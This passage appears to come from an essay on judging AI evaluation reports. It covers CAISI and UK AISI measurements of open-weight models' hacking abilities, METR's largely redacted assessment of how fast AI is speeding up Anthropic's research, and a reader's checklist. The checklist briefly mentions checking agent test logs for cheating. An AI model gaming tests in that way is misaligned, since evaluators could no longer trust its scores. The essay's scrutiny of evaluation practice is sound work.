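The obvious criticism is that the American government finds American models best on tests that only it can run. CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results. That is the right precaution, but outsiders have to take CAISI's word for it. They could have checked if CAISI had published a dated fingerprint of the list beforehand. CAISI also changes the set. By July, it had left out ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University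 of whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks.

The public tests answer the criticism better. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and 39.3% on CAISI's public collection of hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and 70.5%. Z.ai can rerun both tests on its own model, so CAISI would be foolish to invent the results. The unpublished PortBench matters more for a narrower dispute about coding. Z.ai places GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI could let Singapore's institute run PortBench on GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which would persuade more sceptics than a repeat by Britain.

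AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers a narrower question with different tests. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 matched one released five months before it. AISI also ran both on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier.

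The headline gap of "4 to 7 months" fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models even when it came out. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also reports that the gap was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and has since narrowed, but that comparison depends on unpublished internal tests. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so the result is least certain for the most dangerous skills.

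The two institutes agree where their work overlaps most. Both put GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6. Their figures for DeepSeek V4 differ, at eight months and five months, but CAISI's covers five subjects and AISI's covers only cyber. The agreement is useful evidence, though the institutes are close partners and CAISI used AISI's Inspect software, so they could share some mistakes.

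UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 together in July, a few days before its developer planned to release the weights. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they report that it scored 32% on ExploitBench and reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%.

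The joint assessment reports a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report about two weeks earlier gave 21.4%. The difference does not affect the conclusion, but the joint assessment does not explain it. Readers could not have noticed the difference if the institutes had published only a ranking.

Outside estimates are broadly similar. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. SaferAI, a non-profit, also found GLM-5.2 a few months behind on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A government deciding how long it has to prepare should probably plan for four months, even though CAISI's overall figure for DeepSeek V4 is eight months.

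### When a company redacts the evidence

Sometimes the secret material is the developer's own data rather than a set of questions. METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

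METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that about 80% of the speed-up was due to AI.

Readers can examine only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

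The main evidence that remains public is an index of benchmark scores. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The public evidence is therefore consistent with either a modest or a dramatic speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. He wants Congress to obtain the full report.

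The assessment still gave the public valuable information. In August, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), however, Anthropic said in the private version that the overall speed-up had plausibly exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders would probably not have learned this without METR's access, and METR's willingness to publish it is some evidence of its independence.

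In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) sets a higher standard. She works at METR but was writing for herself, some weeks before the Anthropic assessment came out. She accepts that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks outsiders should be able to judge the difficult scientific questions themselves. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier to tell a good evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. She concedes that some redactions are unavoidable.

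Her standard matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was here. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, since details that helped its competitors move faster could increase the risk that METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them safety alone would justify.

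Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November for METR's full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

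Byrne's request is reasonable, because commercial secrecy justifies keeping the evidence from the public but not from everyone. If Anthropic doubts that a committee of politicians can keep the material confidential, it could let AISI's specialists read the full report and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. METR could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the unredacted version now, so that anyone who later reads that version can confirm that it hasn't been altered. Anthropic could also lift most of the redactions after a year or two, since details of how it trained its models should lose much of their commercial value by then.

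### A checklist for reading a government test report

1. What question did the test address? A model's failure at hacking is no evidence about biology.
2. Which version did the institute test, with which safeguards on, and for how long? If the model failed, how hard did the testers try to get its best performance?
3. How many of the tests are unpublished, and does the conclusion hold without them?
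4. Does each important score have an interval and a number of runs? If the report calls a model dangerous, look for an expert score or a threshold that the institute set in advance.
5. Did people check the marking and read the logs for cheating? NIST recommends doing this for tests of agents.
6. Who paid, who could redact the report, and what does the institute's government gain from the result?
7. Has anyone outside the institute seen the questions or repeated any of the test? If not, treat the score as the institute's word, and give it as much weight as the institute's past reports have earned.
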